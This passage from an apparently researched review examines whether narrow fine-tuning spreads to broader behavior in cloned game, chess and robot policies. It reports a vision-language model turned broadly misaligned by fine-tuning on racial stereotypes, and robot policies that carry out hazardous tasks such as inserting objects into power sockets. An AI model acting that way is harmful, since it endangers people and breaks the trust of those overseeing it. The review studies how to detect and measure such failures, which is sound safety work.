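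Fine-tuning could also make the demonstrators harder to tell apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a language model's ability to portray distinct characters, as well as shifting the Assistant toward a darker one. The evidence is that when models answered questionnaires as different personas, their answers seemed less nuanced after harmful fine-tuning. In a cloned policy, the equivalent would be for the πₖ to become more like one another.

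One could distinguish these possibilities by giving the fine-tuned policy recordings of calm and aggressive driving and having it continue from each. This proposed test requires a policy that uses history. If fine-tuning has changed only how much weight the policy gives each driver, a long enough calm recording should still produce calm driving. For example, if the aggressive driver's weight has risen to 90%, three moves that are each four times as likely from the calm driver would lower it to 12%. If the policy's version of the calm driver now behaves differently at one junction, the policy should ram cars there even after a calm recording, and drive as before elsewhere. If the policy has merged the two drivers, both recordings should lead to similar driving in most places.

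### When spillover should occur

The mixture formula describes an ideal predictor. A network will approximate it with a usable demonstrator variable only under certain conditions.

The same demonstrators must appear in different situations. If each person in the data plays only one game, a policy can't learn how someone who rams rivals in a racing game behaves in a foraging game. Xie and colleagues found that a hidden concept had to persist through each synthetic document, which was crucial for the networks to infer it. If a policy's training episodes are short and each covers one game, the policy can form a similar connection only if the same person is recognizable across episodes.

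The demonstrators' conduct must also correlate across situations. Let xₖ be how often demonstrator k commits one act, such as ramming, and yₖ how often the same demonstrator commits another, such as hoarding food. If the policy observes a single case of ramming and updates its weights by Bayes' rule, its expected rate of hoarding changes by

Cov(x, y) / x̄,

where x̄ is the average rate of ramming and the covariance is taken over demonstrators, using their weights. If all demonstrators are equally common, a small gradient step on the scores changes the rate of hoarding in proportion to the same covariance. With no correlation there is no spillover from this source, even if the policy identifies every demonstrator perfectly.

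The covariance also predicts which dispositions will change together. Fine-tuning on ramming should increase hoarding if the players who ram their rivals also tend to hoard food, or generosity if those players tend to be unusually generous. A cluster of harmful dispositions would then reflect a pattern among the recorded players, which experimenters could measure before fine-tuning. Explanations based on overlapping features or similar computation don't predict that the changes will follow this pattern.

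Finally, the policy must receive enough history for the demonstrator's identity to improve its predictions. In a fast game where the screen nearly determines the right button, the player's identity adds little, so training does little to make the network represent it. A longer history helps only if demonstrators act differently from one another in the situations that follow.

### Recovering identity from unlabeled behavior

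Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, tested whether a model can identify who is acting without any labels. Their method, Behavioral INR, borrows from networks that store an image as a function from positions to colors, and treats a policy as a function from states to actions. One network predicts the actions in all episodes, and each episode has its own code of 64 numbers that adjusts the network's activations. Training fits the network and the codes together. For a new episode, the researchers froze the network and fitted only the code, so the code had to capture what was distinctive about how the agent acted.

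Training used the boundaries between episodes but not the identity of the policy that produced each one. Kang and Narasimhan used the identities only afterward, to train a probe to predict the policy from the code. They compared Behavioral INR with several alternatives, most of which compute a code directly from recent states and actions.

The results below come from a test in which the models trained on some states or contexts and then had to recognize the same policies in others. This section gives both figures where Kang and Narasimhan report different values for the same test.

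| Data | Who or what is acting | Behavioral INR | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, largest dataset | Versions of a simulated one-legged robot's controller | 100% | 76% |
| Formula 1 | 21 drivers | 19% | 15% |
| DROID | People operating robot arms | 50% or 67% | 100% or 67% |
| Lichess | Chess players | 50% or 35% | 70% or 49% |

The robot result is the strongest, but it averages only two runs. When Kang and Narasimhan swapped the training and test states, Behavioral INR scored 74%, barely ahead of the best alternative at 72%. With the smallest Hopper dataset, all four main methods scored 100%, so the task could distinguish between them only when it was harder.

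The Formula 1 score is four times the 4.8% expected from guessing, but it fell to 5.3%, close to chance, in the swapped version of the test. The drivers evidently have recognizable habits, though a model trained on one set of races may not recognize them in another. On Lichess, a website for online chess, Behavioral INR ranks behind the best alternative in both sets of figures. The DROID figures are too inconsistent to support any ranking.

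These experiments show that unlabeled behavior can contain enough information to identify who produced it. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary cloned policy would extract this information. Behavioral INR has a built-in variable for an episode's identity and fits it by optimization, whereas an ordinary policy would have to learn a variable for the demonstrator on its own because doing so improves its predictions.

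A model can predict actions accurately without clearly encoding which demonstrator it is imitating. On the largest Hopper dataset, the most accurate alternative to Behavioral INR predicted actions with a median squared error of 0.313, compared with 0.398 for Behavioral INR, but the alternative's codes identified the policy only 76% of the time. A probe may also identify the demonstrator even if the policy doesn't use this information to choose its actions. Steering along the probe's direction would better test whether it does.

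### Mistaking the situation for the person

A model can also identify a demonstrator without learning how it acts. Kang and Narasimhan distinguish how a demonstrator acts in a given state, π(a | s), from how often states, p(s), and actions, p(a), occur overall. If only one driver in the data races in Monaco, a model can identify that driver from the track alone. In the public recordings of simulated robots, beginner and expert controllers often passed through different states, so several methods could tell them apart by the states alone. In the Formula 1 data, information about the track was easier to extract from the codes than information about the driver.

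Such a shortcut would severely limit spillover. Suppose fine-tuning on ramming in one town has raised the aggressive driver's weight to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If recordings from a second town are a thousand times more likely to come from the calm driver, the odds there fall to 9 to 1,000. The policy would drive calmly in the second town even though its demonstrator variable works as the formula requires. An experimenter who saw no spillover could wrongly conclude that the policy had no such variable.

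To reduce this problem, Kang and Narasimhan resampled the robot data to make harder versions in which different policies performed similar actions. They also tested the same policies on states they had held back from training. A dataset for studying spillover should also have every demonstrator act in every kind of situation, so that an agent can only tell them apart by differences in their behavior.

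### Game-playing models cloned from many people

Several recent models learn to play many games by copying recordings of human players. They are good places to look for a demonstrator variable, though none of those below clearly meets the conditions for spillover without text.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 40,000 hours of gameplay from more than 1,000 games. The researchers collected videos that show an image of the player's controller on screen and recovered the button presses from it. The 38,739 videos come from 818 creators, about 47 each, and include both expert and casual players. The same people therefore appear many times, but whether they appear in different games matters more for spillover, and a large number of videos doesn't guarantee that.

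NitroGen generates its next 16 actions from a single frame. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from adding earlier frames, probably because one frame already provided enough context in these action games. The model therefore can't infer a player's style from a sequence of moves. It might still recognize a creator from a single frame, because many training videos show chat windows, subscription prompts or progress trackers particular to their creator. The model could use these overlays as a shortcut for predicting that creator's actions in the training videos, but they wouldn't appear when it plays an ordinary copy of the game.

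NitroGen isn't entirely free of language. Magne and colleagues based it on a robot model and removed that model's language encoder, but they kept an image encoder, SigLIP 2, that learned from images paired with text. The encoder might therefore represent an angry face and a raised weapon similarly, partly because of how people describe them.

NitroGen carries over skills from its earlier training when it is fine-tuned on a game it had not seen. With 30 hours of data from a 3D action game, the fine-tuned model completed up to 52% more combat tasks than a model trained from scratch. The gain was 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game. Magne and colleagues measured success in the new game, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning also changed the model's style in the old ones.

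The models in *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) receive more history. They learned to imitate play from paid annotators and public videos. The first model copied its previous action instead of responding to the screen, because players often hold a key down for many frames. Hiding past actions from the model solved this but also removed the most direct evidence about who was playing, although the earlier frames still showed some effects of those actions.

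In a later version, described in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) restored the past actions. They trained the model on more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players with varied styles. With past actions included, its play looked more human, partly because it held actions for several frames before switching. A larger dataset and a separate component for generating actions greatly reduced the copying problem.

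The researchers measured how much a model relied on the screen by replacing some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and recording how far its predictions changed. Larger models, trained on more data, generally responded more to the frames. But this measure can't distinguish useless copying of past actions from a useful inference about the player's style, since both rely on the action history. Replacing the past actions with those of another player in the same situation would test for a demonstrator variable more directly.

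This later model comes closest to meeting the conditions, but its training included written instructions. A commercial vision-language model inferred from the recordings what a player might have been told to do, such as move toward a certain gate. Many frames have a blank instead of an instruction, and most of the evaluations used no text. Even so, the instructions could have taught the network to group actions by the words that describe them.

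The group released its data and training code, so other researchers could retrain the model with the blank in every frame. To study spillover, they would also need to know which annotator recorded each episode and whether the same annotators played several games. They could then calculate how the annotators' habits correlate, fine-tune the model on one habit in one game, and check whether its play in the other games changes in the direction expected from the correlations.

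## Chess models that imitate players of different strength and style

Chess has better records of individual players than the video games above. The website Lichess has published billions of games with the account names, ratings and moves of both players, and many people have played thousands of games there. A model can learn to imitate these players from their moves alone. Such models represent how strong a player is and reproduce some of what distinguishes one player from another. It is less clear whether a player's habits are linked, so that training a model on one would change the others.

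### Estimating strength from the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on 16 million Lichess games in standard chess notation to predict the next of 32 possible characters. They received no rules, ratings or names. The larger one has 50 million parameters, and 99.8% of its moves were legal.

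Karvonen then trained a probe to tell from the network's activations whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% of the points.) The probe was correct 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network of the same design. Training therefore made the players' strength much easier to extract, although the network never received a rating.

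To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen computed a skill vector by subtracting the network's average activations in games by weak players from those in games by strong players. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations during play cut its score against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program, from 69.6% to 11.9%. More than 98% of its moves were still legal, so the change had not simply broken the network. Adding the vector raised the score only to 72.3%.

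The gain was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where steering raised the network's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players. Most likely, the random moves resembled weak play, so the network predicted more weak play. The mixture formula describes this kind of inference.

However, strength is unusually easy to infer, because almost every move provides evidence about it. A network could represent strength without representing a combination of habits such as aggression and impatience.

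### A weak player simulated by a stronger model

A model that imitates a weak player might fail to represent a threat, or it might represent the threat and still predict a move that ignores it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined these possibilities in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts which move a person with a given rating would make. Maia-2 receives the board and each player's rating category, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, whereas Karvonen's network had to infer the rating. Supplying the rating makes the experiment less informative about how a policy identifies a demonstrator, but it lets researchers change the simulated player while keeping the position and the network the same.

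Jiao and colleagues collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating but predicts the best move at some higher rating and every rating above it. They trained probes for 172 concepts, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once or whether a piece has more attackers than defenders. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 rating categories. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

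The design of Maia-2 probably explains some of this stability. One part of the network processes the board before the rating has any effect, and later parts add to its output without replacing it. Information about a threat could therefore remain available at every rating, whether or not the network used it.

A second experiment tested whether the information was sufficient to choose a good move. If z is the network's final internal state, its output layer gives each possible move a score by calculating

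Wz + b.

Jiao and colleagues retrained only W and b, which make up 8.2% of the parameters, to choose the best move. They did this separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. In another experiment, they left all the weights unchanged and steered the network by strengthening internal features associated with the concept. The results for new positions were as follows:

| Simulated rating | Best move, original network | With steering | With retrained output layer |
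|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining worked even without examples at low ratings. When Jiao and colleagues trained the output layer on internal states from the highest rating alone, it still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, compared with 16.3% for steering with random features.

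At a low rating, Maia-2's internal state still contains most of the information needed to choose the stronger move. The simulated weak player thus differs from a beginner who doesn't notice a threat. Similarly, probes could find both the true and the false answer in the small arithmetic transformers of Joshi and colleagues.

The result comes from a favorable set of positions, in which Maia-2 always finds the best move at its highest rating. The concepts describe only the current board, so the network might still represent long plans less well at low ratings. Successful retraining also doesn't show that Maia-2 normally adjusts its strength in the output layer, which does not receive the rating separately.

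The main lesson for tests of spillover is that an agent can play worse without having lost skill. If an agent performs badly in other tasks after narrow fine-tuning, experimenters could retrain its output layer on good examples of those tasks. A quick recovery from a few examples would suggest that the agent had kept the relevant information but stopped using it. It wouldn't show whether the agent had become hostile or was merely imitating someone less competent.

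The retrained layers also provide a small test of narrow fine-tuning. When Jiao and colleagues applied a layer trained on one concept to positions involving other concepts, it did worse on average than the original in every band except the lowest. Learning to respond to one kind of threat did not make the network a better player in general. But the retraining changed only the output layer, and the rating acts earlier in the network. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same moves, with the rating input fixed at its lowest value, might make its play stronger in every kind of position. This would be a simple test for spillover through the rating, a variable that describes the demonstrator and whose location in the network researchers already know.

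### Models of individual players

The original Maia is a set of nine networks, each trained on games by players of about the same rating. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a separate copy of one network on the games of each of 400 people, all of whom had played at least 20,000. These models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general version, even when the first five moves by each side were excluded.

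The researchers could also identify an unknown player by running all 400 models on 100 of that player's games and choosing the model that predicted the moves most accurately. This method was correct 98% of the time with all moves included, 95% without each side's first five moves, and 55% without each side's first 15. Guessing would be correct 0.25% of the time. The method was correct 98.9% of the time when it used only serious mistakes, so the models reproduce individual weaknesses as well as good moves.

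Fine-tuning a whole network for each person takes a lot of data and computation. With only 1,000 games from a player, the fine-tuned model was less accurate than the general one. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) instead trained a set of small add-on modules that all players share. In chess, each player has a style vector of 256 numbers that determines how much each module contributes. To identify a player, the researchers fit a new vector to 100 of their games and looked for the most similar stored vector.

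This method identified 94.4% of the tested chess players from among 47,864. It also identified 86.7% of the tested players from among 2,000 in Rocket League, a video game in which cars play soccer. Rocket League players can't memorize long sequences of moves as chess players can, so their individual behavior doesn't have to consist of prepared openings. But they might still differ mainly in how they handle the controls, which would identify them without revealing anything like a temperament.

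A model of a person should also predict what happens in new circumstances. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested this by having models of eight elite players play against one another. Hanna trained a general model on games that didn't include these players, then modeled each player's habits using only their games against opponents outside the group. Each pair of models played 10,000 games, which Hanna compared with the real games between the same two players.

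One method replaces the rating input with a vector for each player, and another adjusts the probabilities of the general model's five most likely moves. Adjusting the probabilities brought the models' openings much closer to the real ones. The distance between the two distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, fell from 0.555 with general models on both sides to 0.437. The adjustment didn't improve predictions of wins, draws and losses. The player vectors improved those predictions slightly, reducing the distance from 0.164 to 0.150, but had little effect on openings.

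Hanna also tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players. For openings, the correct assignment gave the best match under the second method and under a combination of both methods. For results, the correct assignment ranked 143rd under the first method and 8,096th under the second. Each pair of players had played only 25 to 131 real games, and samples this small would produce a distance of about 0.32 in openings even if the second method's models were perfect. The openings ranking is therefore more convincing than the size of the remaining error.

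Amadeus shows that habits learned against some opponents can carry over to games against others. But openings carried over best, and they are the part of chess that players most often repeat from memory.

### Whether style is more than opening habits

*Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) defines a player's style as the probability distribution over all the games the player might produce, so two players have different styles if they differ in anything, even just their first move. This definition works for identifying players, but it doesn't distinguish a disposition cluster from a collection of unrelated habits. Identifying a player with near-perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show which of the two the player has.

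There is good evidence that players remain recognizable after the opening. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, 2021) trained a transformer to turn each game into a vector, with games by the same person close together. Given 100 of a player's games, each from move 15 onward, it picked the right person from 2,844 players 86% of the time. Accuracy was 92.6% among players with similar ratings, so it wasn't merely detecting strength. Kang and Narasimhan's method, which was trained without player labels, did considerably worse on Lichess games.

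In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with ten grandmasters. They fine-tuned a copy of Karvonen's network on each grandmaster's games, then compared the probabilities it gave to that player's moves and to the other players' moves. The copies gave higher probabilities to their own players' moves. The difference was largest in the opening but also appeared in the middlegame and endgame. Frisoni and colleagues conclude that the copies learned real strategic preferences, since memorized openings wouldn't affect the later phases.

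This conclusion is too strong, because an opening affects where the pawns stand and which pieces remain long after the last memorized move. A copy could therefore predict a grandmaster's middlegames better because it has trained on more of the positions that the grandmaster's openings lead to. A player could then be recognizable at move 25 mainly because of their choice of opening.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues found evidence of this problem. They split each player's games as White by whether the first move advanced the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the vectors for the two sets were as far apart as vectors for different players. Among highly rated players, the vectors also grouped by preferred first move, even though the transformer had received only the part of each game from move 15 onward.

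Measures that compare whole distributions of positions have the same weakness. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) compared 16 champions by how the board typically looked before and after their moves. Two sets of games by the same champion were always more alike than games by different champions. But the comparison includes the positions as well as the choices made in them, and the champions played in eras with different opening fashions. Sogliuzzo and colleagues recommend checking their measure against opening preferences and blunder rates.

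Omi and colleagues found that style vectors learned from separate sets of one player's games were much more alike than vectors from different players. Each set mixed games from many dates and opponents, so it probably included most of the player's usual openings. A stricter test would compare vectors learned from the same player's games in two different openings.

Their steering experiment is more informative about whether traits cluster. They averaged the style vectors of players who scored high on one measure, such as making good use of a pair of bishops, and subtracted the average vector of all players. Adding this difference to other players' vectors increased that measure and had only modest effects on the rest. If the players who scored high on one measure had also scored high on several others, those measures should have increased too. However, the measures describe features of a position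 and may miss dispositions such as impatience or willingness to take risks.

Several traits do change together in a model that accepts written instructions. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a chess transformer on games paired with descriptions of how each side had played. It then played 2,000 games against Stockfish under each instruction:

| Instruction | Queens traded by move 20 | Share of moves with a pawn | Share of moves giving check | Rating |
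|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 25.1% | 6.8% | 1797 |
| Trade queens early | 66% | 24.1% | 6.7% | 1784 |
| Push pawns aggressively | 18% | 31.9% | 4.4% | 1742 |
| Castle queenside and attack with pawns | 17% | 30.6% | 5.1% | 1717 |
| Attack the king at all costs | 8% | 24.9% | 7.5% | 1647 |

The instruction to attack the king doesn't mention trading queens, but it cut queen trades by almost two-thirds. This could reflect a style in which aggressive players avoid trades, or the logic of chess, since an attack usually needs a queen. The link between attacking and keeping queens may also depend on how people describe aggressive play, because the model was given the style as text. The instruction also lowered the model's rating by 150 points, so a difference in style can easily be confused with a difference in strength.

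### A proposed test with one opening

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on one style in one kind of position and then measured its style in other kinds. McIlroy-Young and colleagues and Frisoni and colleagues trained their models of individual players on complete games, so the training covered every phase the models were tested on. The experiment proposed below is meant to fill this gap.

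The experiment would first test whether human players' habits form a cluster that a model could learn. For players with many games, researchers would measure how often they trade queens when possible, give up material for an attack, move the pawns in front of their own king, or avoid an available draw. They would keep only the measures that stay stable for each player from year to year. They would then check whether, among players of equal rating, risk-taking in one opening predicts these measures in other openings and in endgames. If it doesn't, there is no pattern for a demonstrator variable to represent, and the experiment would need another style.

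The model would learn from game notation, as Karvonen's network did, but with both players' ratings at the start of each game. The ratings would reduce its need to infer strength from the moves, though it would still have to infer style from them. Researchers would then fine-tune two copies on moves 10 to 20 of games with the Sicilian Defense, a common reply when White opens by advancing the king's pawn. One copy would learn from players who take unusually many risks in these positions and the other from players who take unusually few. Pooling games from several players would provide more data than a single player could. The two groups should have the same ratings and make equally serious mistakes in the training moves.

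Both copies would then choose moves in the same positions, taken from other openings and from endgames, so that an opening habit couldn't change which positions each copy faces. The moves leading to each position should also be the same for both copies, and should come from players in neither group, so that any difference in the copies' choices comes from the changed weights.

For marker j, let cⱼ be the difference between the two groups of people outside the Sicilian Defense, and bⱼ the difference between the two copies in the test positions. After putting all markers on a common scale, the researchers would calculate

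β = Σⱼ bⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ cⱼ².

A β of 0 means the copies do not reproduce the human pattern, and a β of 1 means they differ as much as the people do, on average. Suppose the risk-takers trade queens in 20% of their opportunities and the cautious players in 30%, while their copies do so in 24% and 27%. β would be 0.3 on this marker alone. Some markers should have no obvious strategic connection to the training moves, because chess strategy alone could link the others to those moves.

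Matching the training data may not keep the copies equally strong. Frisoni and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the games of any of their ten grandmasters improved the network's results against Stockfish, by amounts that varied by grandmaster. Researchers should measure the strength of both copies. In Badanin's evaluations, 2,000 games were enough to estimate a rating to within about 21 points. Researchers could also vary the rating input of the original model to see how each marker changes with strength, and subtract that effect from the difference between the copies.

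Spillover should be easier to find between phases of a game than between openings. A single game shows how a player who takes risks at move 12 plays at move 40, but it contains only one opening. The network could therefore connect two openings only indirectly, if players with similar habits are recognizable in the positions that follow both.

Even a clear effect in endgames could come from similar computation instead of a demonstrator variable. The control proposed for the symbol data, a network pretrained on sources with no consistent habits, would help separate these explanations. Player models like those of Omi and colleagues could generate one set of games in which each side keeps the same style throughout, and another in which both sides switch to unrelated styles at move 20. If fine-tuning on early moves changed endgame style in a network pretrained on the first set but not in one pretrained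 on the second, similar computation alone would not explain the change.

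## Robot policies built on language models

The most capable robot policies start from models pretrained on images and text from the web, unlike a chess model, which can learn from moves alone. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that fine-tunes a robot policy on one kind of harmful action and then measures whether its unrelated actions also become more harmful. In the closest experiments, researchers either misaligned a vision-language model and scored its written answers, or gave robots hazardous instructions that the robots had never learned to refuse.

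### How developers build a vision-language-action model

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three components of these policies. A visual encoder converts camera images into vectors, a language backbone combines these with a written instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into arm and gripper commands. The encoder and backbone first learn from web data. Developers then train the model by behavior cloning on robot demonstrations, with the instruction as an additional input. One commonly used dataset has about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robots.

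Robot policies built on language models produce movements in different ways. OpenVLA divides each movement into discrete steps and predicts them as if they were words. The models π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, have a separate network for movement, called an action expert.

Suppose that fine-tuning such a robot to handle cups roughly also made it careless around people. The character account could explain this, because the backbone learned from text about careless people and the fine-tuning could have strengthened a careless persona. The shared-computation account would explain it equally well, because many tasks rely on the same features for objects and movement. The carelessness could also have come from the demonstrators, if the people who handled cups roughly were careless in other tasks too.

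The character account can be right only if concepts from text survive robot training and still affect actions. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that many survive. They sampled neurons from π0 and from the vision-language model it was built on, and listed the words that each neuron makes most probable. Groups of related words were about as common after robot training as before.

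Robot training may preserve concepts of harm less well. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested instructions that gave harmful reasons for ordinary kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. In the original models, a probe separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly, but it was much less accurate after robot training, especially when the instruction only implied the harm. Robot training could therefore weaken the concepts through which a harmful persona would spread.

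### Misalignment in a vision-language model

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a Google model that takes images and text and answers in text. Their dataset pairs about 1,800 photographs of faces with questions that invite racial stereotypes and answers that express them. They tested the model on 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only questions, covering general knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

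Another language model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. Gulati and Raval sampled three answers to each question and kept only the worst score, so the results are not percentages of bad answers. The fine-tuned model averaged 70.71 on the questions with images, compared with 1.37 for the original model. It averaged 41.19 on the questions without images.

The effect depended on how much of the model the training could change. Gulati and Raval used low-rank adapters, which leave each weight matrix W as it is and learn a correction to it:

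W′ = W + BA.

B has r columns and A has r rows, so a higher rank r gives training more parameters to adjust. At rank 8, the score was 39.12 with images and 1.19 without. The main results use rank 128. Doubling the rank to 256 raised the score with images only slightly, to 71.38.

Gulati and Raval conclude that tests without images may seriously underestimate misalignment in such models. The warning is sensible, but the gap between the two sets of questions may have more to do with similarity to the training data than with vision. Every fine-tuning example included an image, so questions with images were closer to the training data. At rank 8, an image may even have acted as a cue for misbehavior, as fishing did for the model trained on poisonous fish recipes. The two sets of questions also differ in content. Some of the harmful answers to the image questions were stereotypical, so when the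 model received photographs of people, it may partly have repeated what it had learned about faces.

It is uncertain how little harmful data is enough. Gulati and Raval report a score of 39.12 ± 1.51 when 10% of the training data was harmful, the same as for the rank-8 model trained only on harmful data. One of these figures may be a copying error. Their comparison of mixtures also lacks a model trained only on harmless answers, which would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning on faces alone.

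They also argue that the misalignment occupies few dimensions, because ten directions accounted for 60–70% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations. But this figure describes the activations themselves, not how they differ from the original model's. A network's activations can be concentrated in a few directions for reasons unrelated to misalignment, so the original model might give a similar figure.

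Their steering experiment is better evidence of a shared direction. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations and subtracted a multiple of it from the fine-tuned model's activations. This lowered the score from 70.71 to 50.36 at best, while adding half the difference raised it to 79.17. Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated field lowered the score more, to 40.79.

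Gulati and Raval describe Gemma3-4B as an agent because developers build robots on models of this kind, but in these experiments it only answered questions and did not control a robot. A natural next step would be to build one robot policy on the misaligned model and another on a version fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same questions, then train both on the same harmless demonstrations. If the first robot caused more damage at equal skill, a harmful tendency learned through text would have carried over to physical actions. The experiment would not show whether training on harmful actions leads to broader harmful behavior.

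### Robots that carry out hazardous instructions

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured actions on pairs of tasks that require similar movements but differ in whether the outcome is dangerous. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. They fine-tuned four robot policies on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, then tested them on these tasks and their hazardous counterparts.

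A robot can fail at a hazardous task by dropping the object, so Chen and colleagues also recorded whether it reached a point where the harm was imminent, such as holding the object at the socket. They call this a commitment. The table shows averages for the two policies they also trained to refuse, by adding an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot approaches the hazard and then withdraws.

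| Policy | Fine-tuning data | Safe task completed | Hazardous task completed | Commitment to hazardous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, simulation | Safe tasks only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter, simulation | Safe tasks and refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0, simulation | Safe tasks only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0, simulation | Safe tasks and refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |
| π0, physical arm | Safe tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% | Not averaged |
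| π0, physical arm | Safe tasks and refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% | Not averaged |

The tests with the physical arm used a disconnected power strip and a soft mannequin in place of the baby. As training on the safe tasks progressed, all four policies also got better at the hazardous ones. Chen and colleagues call this hazard amplification.

A rise in hazardous completions after training on harmless data is spillover, but it is not evidence of a worse disposition. By the formula of Domingues and colleagues, a policy that went from 0% to 33% hazardous completions after such training would have a shift of 0.33. In simulation, π0 reached the point of commitment in about 66% of safe trials and 61% of their hazardous counterparts, so it mostly treated the two alike. A robot with a harmful disposition should prefer the hazardous outcome, for instance by putting a fork into a socket when told to put it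 on a tray.

A policy may carry out a hazardous instruction because it doesn't use the information that makes the instruction hazardous, rather than because it is disposed to do harm. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) told π0.5 not to do a task, and it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials. Yet a probe could identify which kind of instruction the policy had received with more than 99% accuracy. In many scenes, the camera image alone triggered a task the policy had practiced.

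Chen and colleagues suggest that robot training may suppress or bypass knowledge of danger that the backbone already had. They note that a separate vision-language model, used as a safety filter, recognized every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every threat to property. This is weak evidence about the robots because the filter is a different model. The probe results in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* are more direct evidence, and suggest that robot training makes some of this knowledge harder to extract.

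After refusal training, most of the remaining failures involved pairs of safe and unsafe cases that looked or sounded alike, such as handing a baby a safe or an unsafe object. The policies had apparently learned which cues should make them withdraw rather than a general concern for safety. A stricter experiment would train refusals only for electrical and fire hazards, then test whether the robot also withdraws from chemical ones. This experiment on beneficial spillover would be easier to run than one on harmful spillover.

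*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) defines misalignment as behavior that violates people's values even when the user's intent is harmless. A test of a robot's disposition should likewise give only harmless instructions, so that any harm comes from how the robot chooses to carry them out.

### Finding features in robot policies

Researchers could also look for a harmful disposition in a policy's activations. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Wang and colleagues used to find persona features in GPT-4o. Given a vector of activations x, it calculates a longer list of numbers,

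f = ReLU(Wx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs the activations as

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢuᵢ,

where uᵢ is a direction of length one for feature i. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes having many features active at once, more heavily if λ is large. As a gripper descends toward a bowl, for example, the autoencoder might use one feature for "arm moving down" and another for "about to close", and leave thousands of others at zero. Researchers infer these labels from when each feature is active, then check them by steering.

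Features are harder to interpret in a robot policy than in a language model. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that a language model's features can be translated into words or matched to passages of text, while a robot policy outputs only movements. They instead found turning points in the arm's path, grouped these into recurring events such as a grasp or a release, and looked for features that changed at those events. Suppressing single features of this kind made OpenVLA fail more often. In π0.5, changing a single feature in the backbone had almost no effect, while changing one in the action expert usually stopped the robot from completing its task, however the feature had been selected.

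In a late layer of OpenVLA, an autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the activations. But when Jin and colleagues replaced the activations with this reconstruction, the robot's success rate fell from 68.0% to 34.8%, so the missing 0.5% evidently mattered for behavior. A disposition could likewise affect a robot's actions without appearing among the autoencoder's features.

A feature for a disposition would also have to be active across many situations. Swann and colleagues (2026) classed at most one feature in ten as general and considered most of the rest memorized from particular episodes, according to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026). Ahmed and colleagues argue that this is because the earlier autoencoder averaged all the activations for a camera frame into one vector. They instead analyzed each part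 of the input separately, and kept a feature's name only if it remained accurate in new episodes.

Many of the resulting features were general. In OpenVLA, fixing one feature at a high value made the arm move in the named way in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The features could also predict failures and help explain them. In π0.5, an alarm based on the features gave a failing episode a higher score than a successful one 99.1% of the time, compared with 98.8% for an alarm based on the full activations. If a gripper closes too soon, the features can show whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or started closing the gripper before reaching the bowl.

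### From words to movements

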